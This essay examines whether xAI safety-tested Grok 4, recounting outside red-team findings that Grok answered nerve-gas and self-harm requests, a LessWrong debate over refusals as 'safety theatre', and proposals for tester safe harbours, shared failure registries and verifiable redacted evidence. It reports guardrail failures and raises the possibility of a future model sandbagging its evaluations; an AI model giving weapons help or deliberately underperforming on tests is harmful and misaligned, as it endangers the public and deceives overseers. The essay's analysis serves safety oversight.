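### Whether xAI tested Grok 4 before release

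The missing model card showed that xAI had not published any safety tests of Grok 4. This does not prove some critics' further claim that xAI had not run any, because companies keep many things private. For example, Stanford CRFM's index gave xAI no credit for disclosing how it had acquired training data or how much energy it had used, but xAI obviously used both data and energy.

Futurism concluded that it was impossible to say whether xAI had done any safety testing before release. Hendrycks said that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations, which is some evidence of such testing, but he gave no results. The removed paragraph about AISI shows only that somebody had tested the model by 20 August, six weeks after the release.

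Obvious failures do make it less likely that a developer tested its refusals properly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that xAI had tested them. Suppose also that a company that had done so would release a model with such failures 20% of the time, and one that had not would do so 80% of the time. After outsiders found the failures, the chance that xAI had tested the refusals would be

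(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

or 20%. That would justify suspicion but not an accusation. The answer also depends on how often companies release models with known faults, and outsiders have little information about that.

Another reason for Marks's doubt, according to Fortune (2025), was that Grok 4 was already showing undocumented behaviour, such as searching for Musk's views before answering political questions. This suggests that xAI had missed the behaviour, had not thought it important or had run out of time to fix it. An outsider would need internal test records, or employees willing to describe them, to tell which of these happened.

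### The dispute on LessWrong

The individual tester published the July results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Members disagreed about whether one could learn anything important about xAI from the failures.

One commenter asked people not to confuse the causes of existential risk (human extinction or permanent loss of control) with "brand safety". In the commenter's view, the danger from a system built like today's models depends mainly on how capable it is. People can make any base model, meaning one not yet trained in how to behave, produce hideous text. Training it not to would have no bearing on whether a future version might take power from humanity and kill everyone.

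The same commenter thought that training a model to be harmless could even have a small downside. Researchers may want to use AI systems to supervise other, less trusted ones, and a model that never refuses might be more useful for that. The commenter was unsure about this and expected the effect to be small compared with that of making models more capable.

Igor, another commenter, agreed that capability was more important but argued that Grok's failure to refuse a request about nerve gas showed that xAI was negligent compared with other developers. The first commenter replied that a company cannot be negligent for skipping a measure that does not reduce the risk, and called such measures safety theatre.

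xAI's August documents changed the argument. A later comment sided with Igor because xAI now said that it relied on safeguards, and not on any lack of ability in the model, to prevent biological and chemical misuse. If the safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic task that it had chosen for itself, and either did not understand this or was lying about it. The writer accepted that it would have been a better sign if xAI had openly called its current safeguards theatre, but that was not the company's position.

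The tester mostly agreed with the first commenter about existential risk and was more concerned about vulnerable people getting self-harm instructions. But the tester also worried that xAI was not publishing dangerous capability evaluations as its models improved, and asked how anyone would know whether a future "Grok 8" was deliberately doing badly on tests (sandbagging).

The first commenter has a good case about loss of control. Whether a model refuses requests about nerve agents doesn't establish whether it seeks power or is dangerous in other ways. But refusals can directly affect the separate threat of a terrorist using a chatbot.

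The argument about competence is also reasonable, but the evidence gives it only limited support. If a company says it blocks a certain kind of request and a plain example gets through, people have some reason to doubt its other safety claims. But a single failure could come from a faulty update or a mistake in one product. Repeated failures across several models are stronger evidence, and Grok had those by early 2026.

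Even Stein-Perlman, one of xAI's harshest critics, considered misuse through a developer's own service a relatively small problem. He argued that a company only has to stop its model from giving people more help than they can get from other models that are poorly protected or downloadable. He also thought developers largely knew how to do this, which makes xAI's failure to do so in July harder to excuse.

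### Protecting testers and sharing what they find

xAI bans the use of Grok to develop chemical or biological weapons, and a tester's request can look exactly like a real attempt. Without permission, the tester risks losing the account or facing legal action. People with reputations or employers to protect may decide not to test at all.

A developer could reduce this risk by promising not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. In return, testers would follow rules such as stopping once they had confirmed a failure, storing any hazardous answers securely and reporting them promptly. A malicious user could pretend to be a tester, so the developer might require people to register before testing the most dangerous subjects. xAI already allows exceptions for trusted safety auditors, but it chooses the auditors and may not include its harshest critics.

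A company's promise would not bind prosecutors. If possessing certain weapons instructions is a crime, a tester could break the law by obtaining them. Governments would have to write an exemption for approved testing, or allow only licensed organisations to do it.

Testers also need somewhere to send their findings, as Ekenstam's early difficulty in reaching xAI showed. A shared reporting system could give each failure a number and send the report to every developer whose model might have the same weakness. This would especially help with jailbreaks, because one that works on Grok may also work on other models. Software companies have used public registers of security flaws for decades.

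The public entry could give the model, date, general subject and number of attempts, but omit the dangerous content. It could also record when the developer received the report and when somebody confirmed the fix. With a system like this, outsiders would have known whether xAI's July filters were a response to the tester's report and whether anyone had checked them properly.

### Reporting standards and redacted evidence

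Better reporting would make both outside tests and developers' own assessments easier to judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess developers' published reports.

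McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. None of them could have been xAI's, because the company did not publish its first model card until that August.

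The standard applies to tests of what models can do, so it does not directly cover tests of whether they refuse. A similar checklist for refusals should include the number of requests on each subject, the number of attempts at each request, the date, the route and the system prompt. It should also cover how often the grader agreed with human experts and how many harmless requests the model refused. None of these details would help anybody make a weapon, but almost every test of Grok left some of them out.

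A developer can also make its claims easier to test. AI Lab Watch suggested that xAI publish results on public sets of requests, share the results of red-teaming its safeguards, or at least state specifically what the safeguards should block. "Grok refuses all plain requests for production instructions for Schedule 1 chemical weapons" would be much easier to check than "Our safeguards are robust," because one failure could disprove it.

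Publishing evidence of a failure is difficult because redacted screenshots are hard to trust and full transcripts may be dangerous. A tester can partly solve this by letting a few trusted reviewers read the full transcript and publish their conclusions. For example, a chemist could report that an answer was accurate, partly accurate or useless without repeating any of it.

The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the transcript on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. A reviewer who received the transcript months later could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the file since that day. Nobody could learn anything useful about the instructions from the hash, provided the transcript was too long and unpredictable to guess.

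A hash proves that a file existed, but the tester could have made up the answer before calculating the hash. A reviewer could confirm that the text came from Grok by watching the test live, opening the conversation on xAI's website or asking xAI to check its logs. Only the last of these would require the company's cooperation.

Delaying publication helps with jailbreaks, since a tester can withhold the method until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. It is less useful for weapons instructions, which stay dangerous after the developer has improved the model. Reviewers would have to restrict access to those instructions indefinitely and publish enough about the test for readers to judge the conclusion without seeing them.
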